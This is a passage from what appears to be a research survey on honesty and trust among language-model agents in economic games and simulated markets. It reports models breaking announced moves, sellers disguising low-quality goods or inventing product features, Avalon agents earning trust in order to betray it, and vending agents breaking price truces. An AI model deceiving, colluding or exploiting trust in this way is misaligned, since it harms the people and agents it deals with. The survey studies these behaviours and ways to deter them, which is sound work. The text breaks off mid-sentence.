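None of the models is simply honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in one game and 96.7% in another. Claude kept its word every time in the Weakest Link and broke it most of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. (The paper also gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the lower figure is Claude's and the higher one is Llama's.)

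### What a written plan can show

In about four fifths of the breaches across these 18 groups, the agent already planned to do something other than what it announced. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where agents usually announced what they had planned and then did something else. For example, an agent that had promised to volunteer may have backed out once others promised too.

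The plans are weaker evidence of intent than they look. When an agent chose its final move, its prompt included its earlier plan, so the plan may have influenced the move as well as predicted it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, found much less sign of deliberation. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in one-off versions of the six games. The researchers assigned the announcements, and the agents broke them in 56.6% of cases. Most models' explanations usually showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise. The agents may have had less reason to mention announcements they hadn't chosen or been asked to plan. So how premeditated a breach looks depends partly on what the researchers ask the agent to write.

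The agents in the companion study broke their announcements for gain less often when doing so harmed the group. They took 38.4% of these chances, compared with 72.9% of the chances that did the group no harm.

### Honest announcements of selfish moves

Over the ten rounds, broken announcements in the repeated games followed four broad patterns:

- Some rates stayed high throughout, as with GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma and Llama in the El Farol Bar.
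- Some fell quickly, most sharply for Claude in the Diner's Dilemma, from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second. The rate then stayed between 12% and 28%.
- Others fell gradually. Llama's rate in the Weakest Link went from 72% to 10%, and Claude's in the Tragedy of the Commons from 95% to 41%.
- Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma clearly got worse, going from 10% to about 33%.

The payoffs suggest that Claude's sudden drop came from announcing its orders more honestly, not from cooperating more. In the Diner's Dilemma, an expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner always gains by switching to the expensive dish, because it is worth 5 more and adds only 1.20 to the diner's share of the bill. But everyone gets 2 if all order the expensive dish and 3 if all order the cheap one. The Claude agents averaged almost exactly 2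 in every round. In the first round they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Afterwards they kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly said so.

In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both broke nearly every announcement at first, but by the last round they broke only 5% and 8%. Only the Claude agents became more generous, and their average payoff in the last round was higher, at 6.07 compared with 5.03 for GPT-5.2. Each token given adds half a token to the group's total, so these payoffs mean that Claude agents gave about two tokens each and GPT-5.2 agents gave almost nothing.

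Ten rounds are too few to catch a patient exploiter. In the earlier example with twenty buyers, a strategic seller honours the first sixteen deals, so an observer who stopped after ten would see only good behaviour.

### Broken announcements that exploit nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke their word as often as GPT-5.2 agents. The GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got a payoff of 2. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99, close to the best result the group could reach together.

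Neither case is trust exploitation. The Llama agents treated each other better than they had announced. The GPT-5.2 agents did try to mislead, but there was hardly any trust to exploit, since they gave each other an average trust score of 1.17 out of 5.

The Llama agents' trust scores were even lower, at 1.07, although their partners had cooperated almost every time. The scale runs from "will definitely defect/lie" to "reliably follows through", so it conflates whether a partner keeps its word with whether it does any harm. Claude agents' trust in each other rose to 2.92 even as they kept ordering at each other's expense.

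### When different models share a table

The other 108 combinations mixed two models. One agent of a different model announced first or last, or two of them announced second and fourth. These are the average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma when the single agent announced first:

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
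| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The researchers attribute them to Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting its own order to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. On this reading, Llama orders the cheap dish because the others promise to, and they then take advantage of it.

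The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how often Llama ordered the cheap dish. Everyone at a table pays the same share of the bill, so a diner who orders the expensive dish always ends up 5 ahead of one who orders the cheap dish. The Claude agents' payoffs imply that they almost never ordered the cheap dish, so Llama's shortfall of 2.60 among them means it did so in about 52% of rounds. The same calculation gives about 31% among GPT-5.2 agents.

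But the Claude agents broke their word in only 14% of rounds, so they had mostly announced the expensive dish. The GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs in 79%, so they had mostly promised the cheap one. If false promises had misled Llama, it should have ordered the cheap dish more often among the GPT-5.2 agents, but it ordered it less often.

Announcements seem to have some influence. The paper also reports how often Llama's order matched another agent's announcement. Combined with the figures above, this implies that Llama ordered the cheap dish about three quarters of the time when a Claude agent had announced it, and about half the time when the Claude agent had announced the expensive one. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, likewise found that non-binding messages mostly made four small open models play more steadily in repeated games.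 Still, around four fifths of Llama's cheap orders among Claude agents came when a Claude agent had honestly announced the expensive dish.

Most of this can be explained more simply. Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it did in the all-Llama groups, and any model that doesn't will profit. When a single Claude agent announced last among four Llama agents, it earned 5.54, against 1.98 for each of them, but broke its word in only 15% of rounds, so it mostly took advantage of them openly.

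One result fits neither explanation. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53, which reverses the result for a single Llama agent.

A payoff gap isn't always a sign of exploitation. The largest gap in the study was in the El Farol Bar game, where a single Claude agent averaged 8.55 while four Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, which pays nothing whatever the others do, so the Claude agent didn't lower their payoffs by going to the bar.

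### Earning trust in order to betray it

An agent that breaks its word in the first round hasn't built up any trust to exploit. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, April 2026) reports on 188 games of Avalon, in which building trust is part of the strategy, played by agents running on GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, three players are secretly good and two are evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and any evil player on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail, and the good side wins if three succeed, unless the evil players can then identify Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

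Five agents played 50 games in a row. They learned everyone's role after each game and kept notes on one another. Ellawela counted the favourable words in the notes from the first 20 games and compared the two agents who received the most with the two who received the fewest. Over the next 30 games, the better-regarded pair got 46% more places on teams, or 38% more excluding the times leaders chose themselves.

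This compares two players with two others in a single series. Some of the players' reputation was probably luck. All five ran on the same model, and other players called one of them, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after games on the good side and never after games on the evil side. A player who happened to draw good roles would collect more praise, even though past roles did not affect the draw for the next game. Some agents recognized this problem, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player was evil this time.

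In Ellawela's games, evil players sometimes let early missions succeed so that others would trust them later. They did so in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 games in the same comparison and in 27 of 76 others. Ellawela had told the evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy, so their dishonesty wasn't spontaneous, but the model decided when to let missions succeed. Each success brings the good side closer to winning, and Ellawela doesn't report whether this strategy helped the evil players.

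The pattern also appeared in an experiment that merely allowed deception. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a leader publicly signalled an intention and privately chose an action, and the two didn't have to match. While the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. As the crisis grew more serious, its actions went further than its signals. That is close to trust exploitation, though a leader that started out sincere could also behave this way if it escalated under pressure.

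### Training for profit

The agents discussed so far were ordinary models following instructions. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen asked whether training an agent to make money would also make it less honest. In their setup, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers for up to six rounds. Each has a limit, the worst price it should accept, and in some negotiations only one side knows both limits.

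The better-informed side was already misleading before any training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B all averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in that role on an honesty scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 4 is fully helpful. Even so, the informed side got only 28% to 42% of the available gain, although theory predicts it should get most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that its claims weren't convincing enough to move the price, while the uninformed side opened with ambitious offers and drew concessions.

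They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its own share of the gain. When they trained the seller, two training methods raised its prices by 35% and 47% of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 and 0.72 points. With the more aggressive method, the average price slightly exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The seller also closed fewer deals. When they trained the buyer instead, its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points.

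Training did not reward lying, but the drop in honesty ratings may partly reflect higher asking prices, because the judge, another language model, saw the price offers as well as the messages. In one example, a model trained in both roles acted as the seller and wrote almost the same bland message about a fair price as the untrained model. But it asked for $7.00 instead of $5.50, which was above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and its honesty rating was 0 instead of 2. The agents also kept no memory between bargains, so a dishonest seller had no reputation to lose, unlike sellers in markets with ratings.

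Newer models have broken agreements in a longer business simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Claude also ended with the highest average balance, though these counts don't show how much of that came from broken deals. The truces were agreements to coordinate prices, so breaking one by undercutting rivals would have benefited customers.

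## Can ratings keep markets of language-model agents honest?

A seller with no memory or record has no reputation to lose, so public ratings might make language-model agents more honest. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested this in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market where GPT-4o plays ten buyers and ten sellers for ten rounds.

In each round, a seller decides how many high- and low-quality goods to make and which quality to advertise. A high-quality item costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to a buyer, while a low-quality one costs $2 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the price at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each seller's totals become public after a delay, but a seller can wipe its record by re-entering the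 market.

| What the seller delivers | What the seller advertises | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality | High quality | 6 | −4 |
| High quality | Low quality | −1 | 9 |

The researchers told sellers to maximise their total profit and said they could advertise any quality, but never told them to deceive anyone. Runs averaged 357 sales, of which 45.8, or about 13%, were low-quality goods advertised as better than they were.

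The sellers cheated far less than would have been profitable. A seller's budget of $18 per round pays for nine disguised items, which bring in $54, or four honest high-quality ones, which bring in $16. If every seller had cheated as much as possible, they would have earned $5,400 in total. They earned $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have made by selling only high-quality goods honestly.

No seller lost customers, because buyers had plenty of money and bought everything on offer, even from badly rated sellers. The sellers may not have realised this, since their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some goods might not sell. Fear of losing customers could therefore still explain this restraint. The experiment shows how GPT-4o behaves when told that ratings may matter, but not whether ratings would keep sellers honest in a market where buyers avoid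 cheats.

### What the sellers said they would do

In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller one question about each of five known weaknesses of rating systems. Each question offered two answers, one of which exploited the weakness. The sellers' memories didn't store the questions or answers, so these couldn't affect later play.

| Weakness | What the exploiting answer proposed | Share of answers |
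|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in an imagined final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Reset an identity that has many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers have no record to go on | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to gain a high rating quickly, perhaps to use later | 23.2% |
| Rating lag | Cheat before the bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

The agents chose cheating most often when asked about exit, as reputation theory would predict, and real eBay sellers also received more complaints shortly before they disappeared. But the agents' answers are weak evidence of what they were planning, because the questions suggested cheating to agents that might never have thought of it, sometimes with a reminder that it would maximise profit. The exit question asked about a hypothetical last round, so the 100% shows that GPT-4o recognised when cheating would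 be profitable, not that it was already planning to cheat.

Some questions didn't match the seller's situation. Every seller read in the re-entry question that it had collected bad reviews through fraud, whatever its actual record. In all ten rounds, the question about the initial window described the market as if it had just opened. The question about value imbalance proposed price cuts that the rules didn't allow.

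Sellers actually re-entered the market 10.6 times per run, about one in ten of their turns. Alongside the answers, Lei and colleagues report that 26% of listed goods were in disguise. This is twice the share in the sales figures above, and they don't explain the difference. All these averages come from only five runs with one model released in 2024.

### A deposit that makes lying expensive

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a *truth warrant* to a claim. This is a deposit that the seller gets back if the claim is true and loses if a buyer successfully challenges it. The deposit on a claim of high quality was $8, and a challenge cost the buyer $1.

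Suppose a seller makes a low-quality item for $2, sells it as high quality for $8 and attaches a warrant backed by an $8 deposit. If nobody challenges the claim, the seller gains $6. If the buyer challenges it, the seller forfeits the deposit to the buyer and ends up $2 behind, while the buyer ends up $3 ahead instead of $4 behind.

This works even if only some buyers challenge. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8*p*, which is less than the 4 from an honest high-quality sale when *p* is above 1/4. Buyers also have a good reason to challenge, since they spend $1 to recover $8.

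| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality goods sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| High-quality goods sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers and sellers both gained, mainly because sellers switched to high-quality goods. An honest high-quality sale creates $8 of value for the buyer and seller together, while a low-quality sale disguised as high-quality creates $2 and gives the seller $6 at the buyer's expense.

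The deposit can't fully explain the fall in cheating, though. Warrants were optional, and buyers bought everything with or without one, so, as Lei and colleagues point out, a rational seller would cheat without a warrant and keep the full $6. The sellers who still cheated seem to have gone unpunished, because reported profits exactly match what sellers would have earned if no one had lost a deposit over a disguised sale. Either these sellers offered no warrant or their buyers didn't challenge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the sellers' instructions, which in this version described the penalty for a false claim in detail.

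Warrants should work better if buyers refuse any claim of high quality that has no warrant. An honest seller can post the deposit at no cost, while a cheat would have to risk $8 on every sale. A warrant can then make a claim believable even from a newcomer or in the last round. Without warrants, buyers who considered sellers' incentives would expect every claim of high quality to be false, and only low-quality goods would sell.

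### When sellers are under pressure

Lei and colleagues then posted messages about financial trouble in a channel that all the sellers could read. The table shows the average number of disguised sales per run.

| Message to the sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A large loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

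Warrants nearly eliminated cheating in the first two cases but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces the profit on honest sales. But the platform kept prices and costs the same, and only the message the sellers read changed. The result could also be due to chance. With warrants, the number of disguised sales in the price war had a standard deviation of 7.8 across the five runs, almost as large as the average.

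It is also odd that sellers under pressure cheated much less than the 45.8 times per run in the original market with ratings only. Sellers could talk to one another in the pressure runs but not in the original market, so it isn't clear how much the pressure messages or the conversations affected them.

### Warrants with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, ran a similar market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. They report that agents deceived buyers and that deposits on claims limited the deception. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as language models and present their own results as a replication.

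However, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper on what appears to be the same experiment, lists seven scripted sellers, including one that always cheats and one that is honest until the last round. If the experiment is the same, the sellers' cheating was scripted, and the results are evidence about human buyers rather than language models.

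Those buyers did value warrants. A product with a warrant sold about 0.31 more units per round than one without, and its seller made a first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner. But buyers earned less overall than in the market with ratings alone. The designers had set the price of warranted goods 20% higher without giving buyers more money, and some buyers paid to challenge claims that were true.

The deposit was also too small to make lying unprofitable. A seller who made a low-quality item for 2 and sold it with a warrant for 12 would still gain 2 after losing the deposit of 8, compared with 6 for an honest sale with a warrant. By the working paper's formula, the lie would lose money only if the deposit were above 10, the price minus the cost of the low-quality item.

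### When the platform sees only complaints

The experiments with warrants assume that the platform judges every challenge correctly. Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty for a platform that sees only complaints in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026). Complaints are a noisy signal, because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues assume the signal is also biased, because buyers scrutinise highly rated sellers less and so complain about them less often when misled. A seller with a good reputation can then lie at less risk than one with a poor reputation.

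Their rule, CARP, gives each seller a reputation between 0 and 1. In every round, the reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 and then falls by

penalty = *c* × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ),

or by nothing if the complaint rate is below τ. Here *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty, τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, and λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations.

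In the main experiments, λ was about 3.6 and τ about 7.5%. Satisfied buyers complained 5% of the time, so an honest seller with that complaint rate loses nothing. If the rate rises to 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*, and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c*.

The platform can estimate τ from the lowest complaint rates in the market, as long as enough sellers are nearly honest. It can't estimate λ this way because it never learns which misled buyers stayed silent, so its designers have to make an assumption about how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises.

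Yang and colleagues tested the rule on sellers run by Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each seller knew some of a real product's true features, saw what its rivals advertised, and wrote a listing for the product. Under pressure to beat their rivals, the models fabricated features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when told to list only genuine ones.

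Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under a beta reputation score, and 91% under a flat penalty that forgave no complaints. CARP also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. But the sellers in this comparison had help responding to penalties, and that help proved essential.

### Why a penalty may not change a language model's behaviour

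On its own, the penalty hardly changed what the sellers wrote. A rational seller would work out that false claims reduced its sales and stop making them. A language model responds to its prompt, and may never connect a fall in sales with a feature it invented two rounds earlier. A penalty large enough to deter the seller in the theory may therefore have no effect on a language model.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, SPARC, adds a short note to the seller's prompt after its reputation falls. The note attributes the fall to whatever the seller last changed in its listing and tells it to reverse that change. When the note appeared only after a fall, sellers went back to inventing features once their reputations recovered. When a version of it stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17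 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of the same length, added at the same times, had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. The evidence is mixed. The note never mentions honesty, and sellers who faced no penalty never received it and kept fabricating. But the note gives an order, which the neutral note doesn't, so a seller that simply obeyed would behave the same way as one that cared about its sales. A platform also can't normally edit a seller's prompt, although it could send a similar message whenever it lowered a rating.

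Explaining the incentive was much less effective. When the prompt stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, the models often wrote about correcting themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%.

The models were also bad at exploiting the rule. Yang and colleagues told some sellers that the platform forgave a few complaints and instructed them to stay just below the limit. A perfectly rational seller could do this indefinitely while misleading about 2% of buyers. The language models overshot the limit, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed. They did more harm than a perfectly rational seller would have, misleading 24% to 35% of buyers.

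### Experts whose customers can't judge the work

Reputation can also fail because buyers don't act on it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied markets for expert services using GPT-5.1. Four experts compete for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer has a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. The expensive treatment solves both kinds, but the cheap one solves only small problems, so a dishonest expert can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

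In half the markets, customers could recognise each expert and remember their own dealings with it, and in the other half the experts were anonymous. None of the markets had public ratings. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a big problem. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules.

| Experts | Anonymous | Recognisable |
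|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The goals given to the experts mattered far more than whether customers could recognise the experts. Recognition raised customers' combined earnings from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when the experts were maximising their own payoffs. Customers could have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

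Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to cheap experts who cheated them, so an expert had little reason to protect its reputation. Everyone also knew which round was last. Standard theory predicts that reputation won't help in that case, though it did help somewhat among humans.

Legal liability was more reliable. When the rules required experts to solve every problem, all the customers entered the market, even with only one round. Experts told to care about their own payoffs, or given no goal, still overcharged for small problems. Like a warrant, liability doesn't depend on future business, but the experimenters made it impossible for experts to break the rule, and no court can do that.

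### A fraudster with many accounts

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, May 2026) tested models as buyers rather than sellers, in a simulated used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve seller accounts over 50 rounds. The newest models in these studies, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took turns as the buyers. Gemini 3 Flash also ran all the sellers, including a fraudster that controlled several accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones.

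A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the fraudster replaced the account with a new one that started with a rating of 0.8.

Ratings still separated the two groups clearly. Honest sellers stayed close to a perfect score, while fraudulent accounts sank to between 0.4 and 0.5. With three fraudulent accounts out of twelve, fraud brought in less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it brought in 10% to 17%, well below the fraudster's share of the accounts. But buyers made about 40% fewer purchases than with three. Claude and GPT buyers fell for more fraudulent offers than Gemini buyers did.

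These figures all come from markets with visible ratings, so they don't measure how much the ratings contributed. Buyers could also protect themselves by checking prices and descriptions or buying less. Karten and colleagues found that buyers didn't systematically use the gap in ratings. When the researchers instructed Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating before buying, the fraudster's share of revenue fell by roughly 30% in markets where half the accounts were fraudulent.

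## Can language-model agents tell whom to trust, and do they act on it?

The car buyers who made no systematic use of sellers' ratings could have failed to read the evidence about each seller, to form a belief from it, or to act on that belief. An agent that fails at any of these steps can end up dealing with cheats. An exploiter has to work to mislead an agent that forms accurate beliefs and acts on them, but may not need to mislead one that ignores its own suspicions.

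### Sending money to a partner who may keep it

In a *trust game*, one player sends money to another, the money triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender does badly, the amount sent doesn't show whether it misjudged the receiver or failed to act on a correct judgment.

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had six language models play the sender for ten rounds, with $10 to spend in each. The receiver was a program that always returned the same share, which was nothing, half or everything. The sender was told how many rounds were left and how much the receiver had returned on average. The most a sender could finish with was $100 if the receiver returned nothing, $150 if it returned half and $300 if it returned everything. The table shows how much of that maximum two of the models earned under different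 instructions.

| Model and instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Receiver returns half | Receiver returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini, be helpful | 92% | 98% | 96% |

When told to maximise profit, o3-mini entrusted almost nothing to anyone. It earned about $120 from the receiver that returned everything, which means it sent only about $10 of its $100. A similar model, o1-mini, did much the same. It reasoned as if the game had a single round, in which a selfish receiver would keep whatever it got. That would be right if the receiver were certain to be selfish, but a sender who never sends anything can't find out whether the receiver is selfish. DeepSeek-R1 first sent small amounts to test the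 receiver, then adjusted.

When instructed to seek risk, o3-mini sent the full $10 in all ten rounds to a receiver that never returned anything. When instructed to be "helpful", it sent about $94 in total to a receiver that returned everything and only about $8 to one that returned nothing. Whether the model acted on a receiver's record therefore seems to have depended on the instruction. An exploiter could cheat the risk-seeking version from the first round, without first building a reputation for honesty.

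Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, trained a receiver to exploit the investor instead of following a fixed rule. They recorded each model's investments over many ten-round games and trained a neural network to predict them. They then used reinforcement learning to find the repayments that earned the receiver the most against this network, and tested the trained receiver against the real model. The investor had 20 units per round, so the receiver could earn at most 600 per game.

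The receiver earned 377 from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from human players in an earlier study. It was able to keep most of the money because GPT-3.5 went on investing after poor repayments. Gemini 1.5 responded more strongly to how much it got back and finished slightly ahead, with 224 to the receiver's 205. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than half their money, even after high repayments. The receiver had to repay them generously from time to time to keep them investing, and it ended up with less than they did.

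That caution cost GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 money when they played another receiver, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to split the earnings evenly. The models steadily reduced their investments even after moderate repayments, so both sides earned little.

In a second task, an adversary used an early good impression to steer models toward one of two options. The models chose 100 times, and the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. It rewarded the favoured option heavily at the start, then placed the other option's rewards in rounds when it expected the model to choose the favoured one. Gemini 1.5's rate of choosing the favoured option rose from 38% to 94%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 62% to 95%. GPT-3.5 kept trying the alternative and reached only 68%. These are all old models, but later experiments have found similar problems in newer ones.

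### What a model knows about its opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, separated belief from action by looking inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- repeated games with two actions, against an opponent who chose at random with fixed probabilities
- a simple form of poker with three players and twenty cards
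- the Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide this from the others

The researchers recorded the numbers inside the network just before the model chose its move. They then used a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict a hidden fact from those numbers, such as the opponent's card. They call this prediction the model's internal belief. They also asked the model to state the same fact in words.

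The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the Chameleon's secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method. To check that the probes weren't doing the reasoning themselves, they trained the same kind of predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor was nearly as good as the probes at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, so the language model had already done some of the reasoning for that task.

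The models' beliefs became less accurate as the inference took more steps. When the prompt described two types of opponent with different probabilities, the larger models' internal beliefs were right about the type more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A seller who is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones poses a similar problem.

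### How beliefs change with new evidence

Suppose one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and another with probability 0.63. Under Bayes' rule, each time the opponent plays A, the odds on the second type are multiplied by 2.25 (0.63/0.28), regardless of the round. Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in the early rounds but by too little later. Sobotka and colleagues measure the change in the logarithm of the odds, so a change half as large as it should be would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

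Slow updating like this helps a player who earns trust and then betrays it. Suppose an agent puts the odds that its partner is honest at 64 to 1, and each betrayal should halve those odds. Six betrayals should bring the odds down to even, but an agent that updates half as fast, halving them only every two betrayals, needs twelve. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the models would adjust to a change in behaviour, though, because their opponents never changed theirs.

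In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to recover from Llama's internal state than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test this strategy, and a move that is easy to recover may not influence the model's decision much.

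Newer models were also asked the questions in words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs. Both still got worse at updating their beliefs as the game went on, but more slowly.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a different fault in Llama 3.1 70B. They collected 1,084 of its stated beliefs during two-player poker and compared them with two exact calculations. One used only the cards, while the other also used Bayes' rule to account for the opponent's actions. Llama's beliefs were closer to the cards-only calculation, so it made too little use of its opponent's actions. The difference was small, at 0.014 in a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, but too consistent to be chance.

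When Llama did change its beliefs, it changed them three to six times too much, and the size of the change barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, but it looks more like noise than slow updating. Part of the contrast with Sobotka and colleagues' results may come from the method. Ilanyan and Jain measured only Llama's stated beliefs, which Sobotka and colleagues found followed Bayes' rule less closely than its internal ones in early rounds.

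A player that mostly ignores how its opponent bets is hard to give a false impression, but it may still make mistakes that an opponent can exploit. Llama gave very weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. In the one-bet poker game, calling is profitable if more than a third of bets are bluffs. A player that put the share at 17% would fold, and a bluffer would take the pot without having prepared any deception.

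### Beliefs that don't reach the move

An accurate belief is useful only if the model acts on it. In about 95% of the two-action games, the model would have scored higher by playing the best reply to its own internal belief. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored about 34, but it would have scored more than 97 by playing that best reply.

One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best move, Llama often chose it with a probability above 90%, but it was much less likely to choose B when B was best. Llama still preferred A when the researchers swapped the labels.

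Sobotka and colleagues also altered the internal belief directly, by adding numbers to the network's activity that should make it expect a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the belief had only a small influence on the move. Stating the belief in the prompt changed the model's choices more but did not reliably improve its payoffs.

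Extra information in the prompt could hurt performance. Llama found the best reply 94% of the time when the prompt gave only the possible payoffs and the record of play, but it did worse when the prompt also listed the strategies the opponent might be using.

GPT-5.4 mini, one of the newer models, had a small gap between its stated beliefs and its actions in two-action games. Acting on those beliefs would have earned a higher payoff in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 28.1% in three-action games.

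### Finding a saboteur

Sarker and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether agents use what they know about one another in a series of negotiations called TASMAN. Five parties negotiate over a project with five issues and four options per issue, for 1,024 possible deals. Each party values the options differently and has a private minimum it should accept. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes with four votes, including the proposer's.

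One party is a saboteur that secretly wants the talks to fail. Every game had at least seven deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties, so they could always have reached agreement without the saboteur. The same parties played 20 different games in a row. They carried their trust scores from game to game but not their memories of what anyone had said. After each game, they updated the scores in one of three ways:

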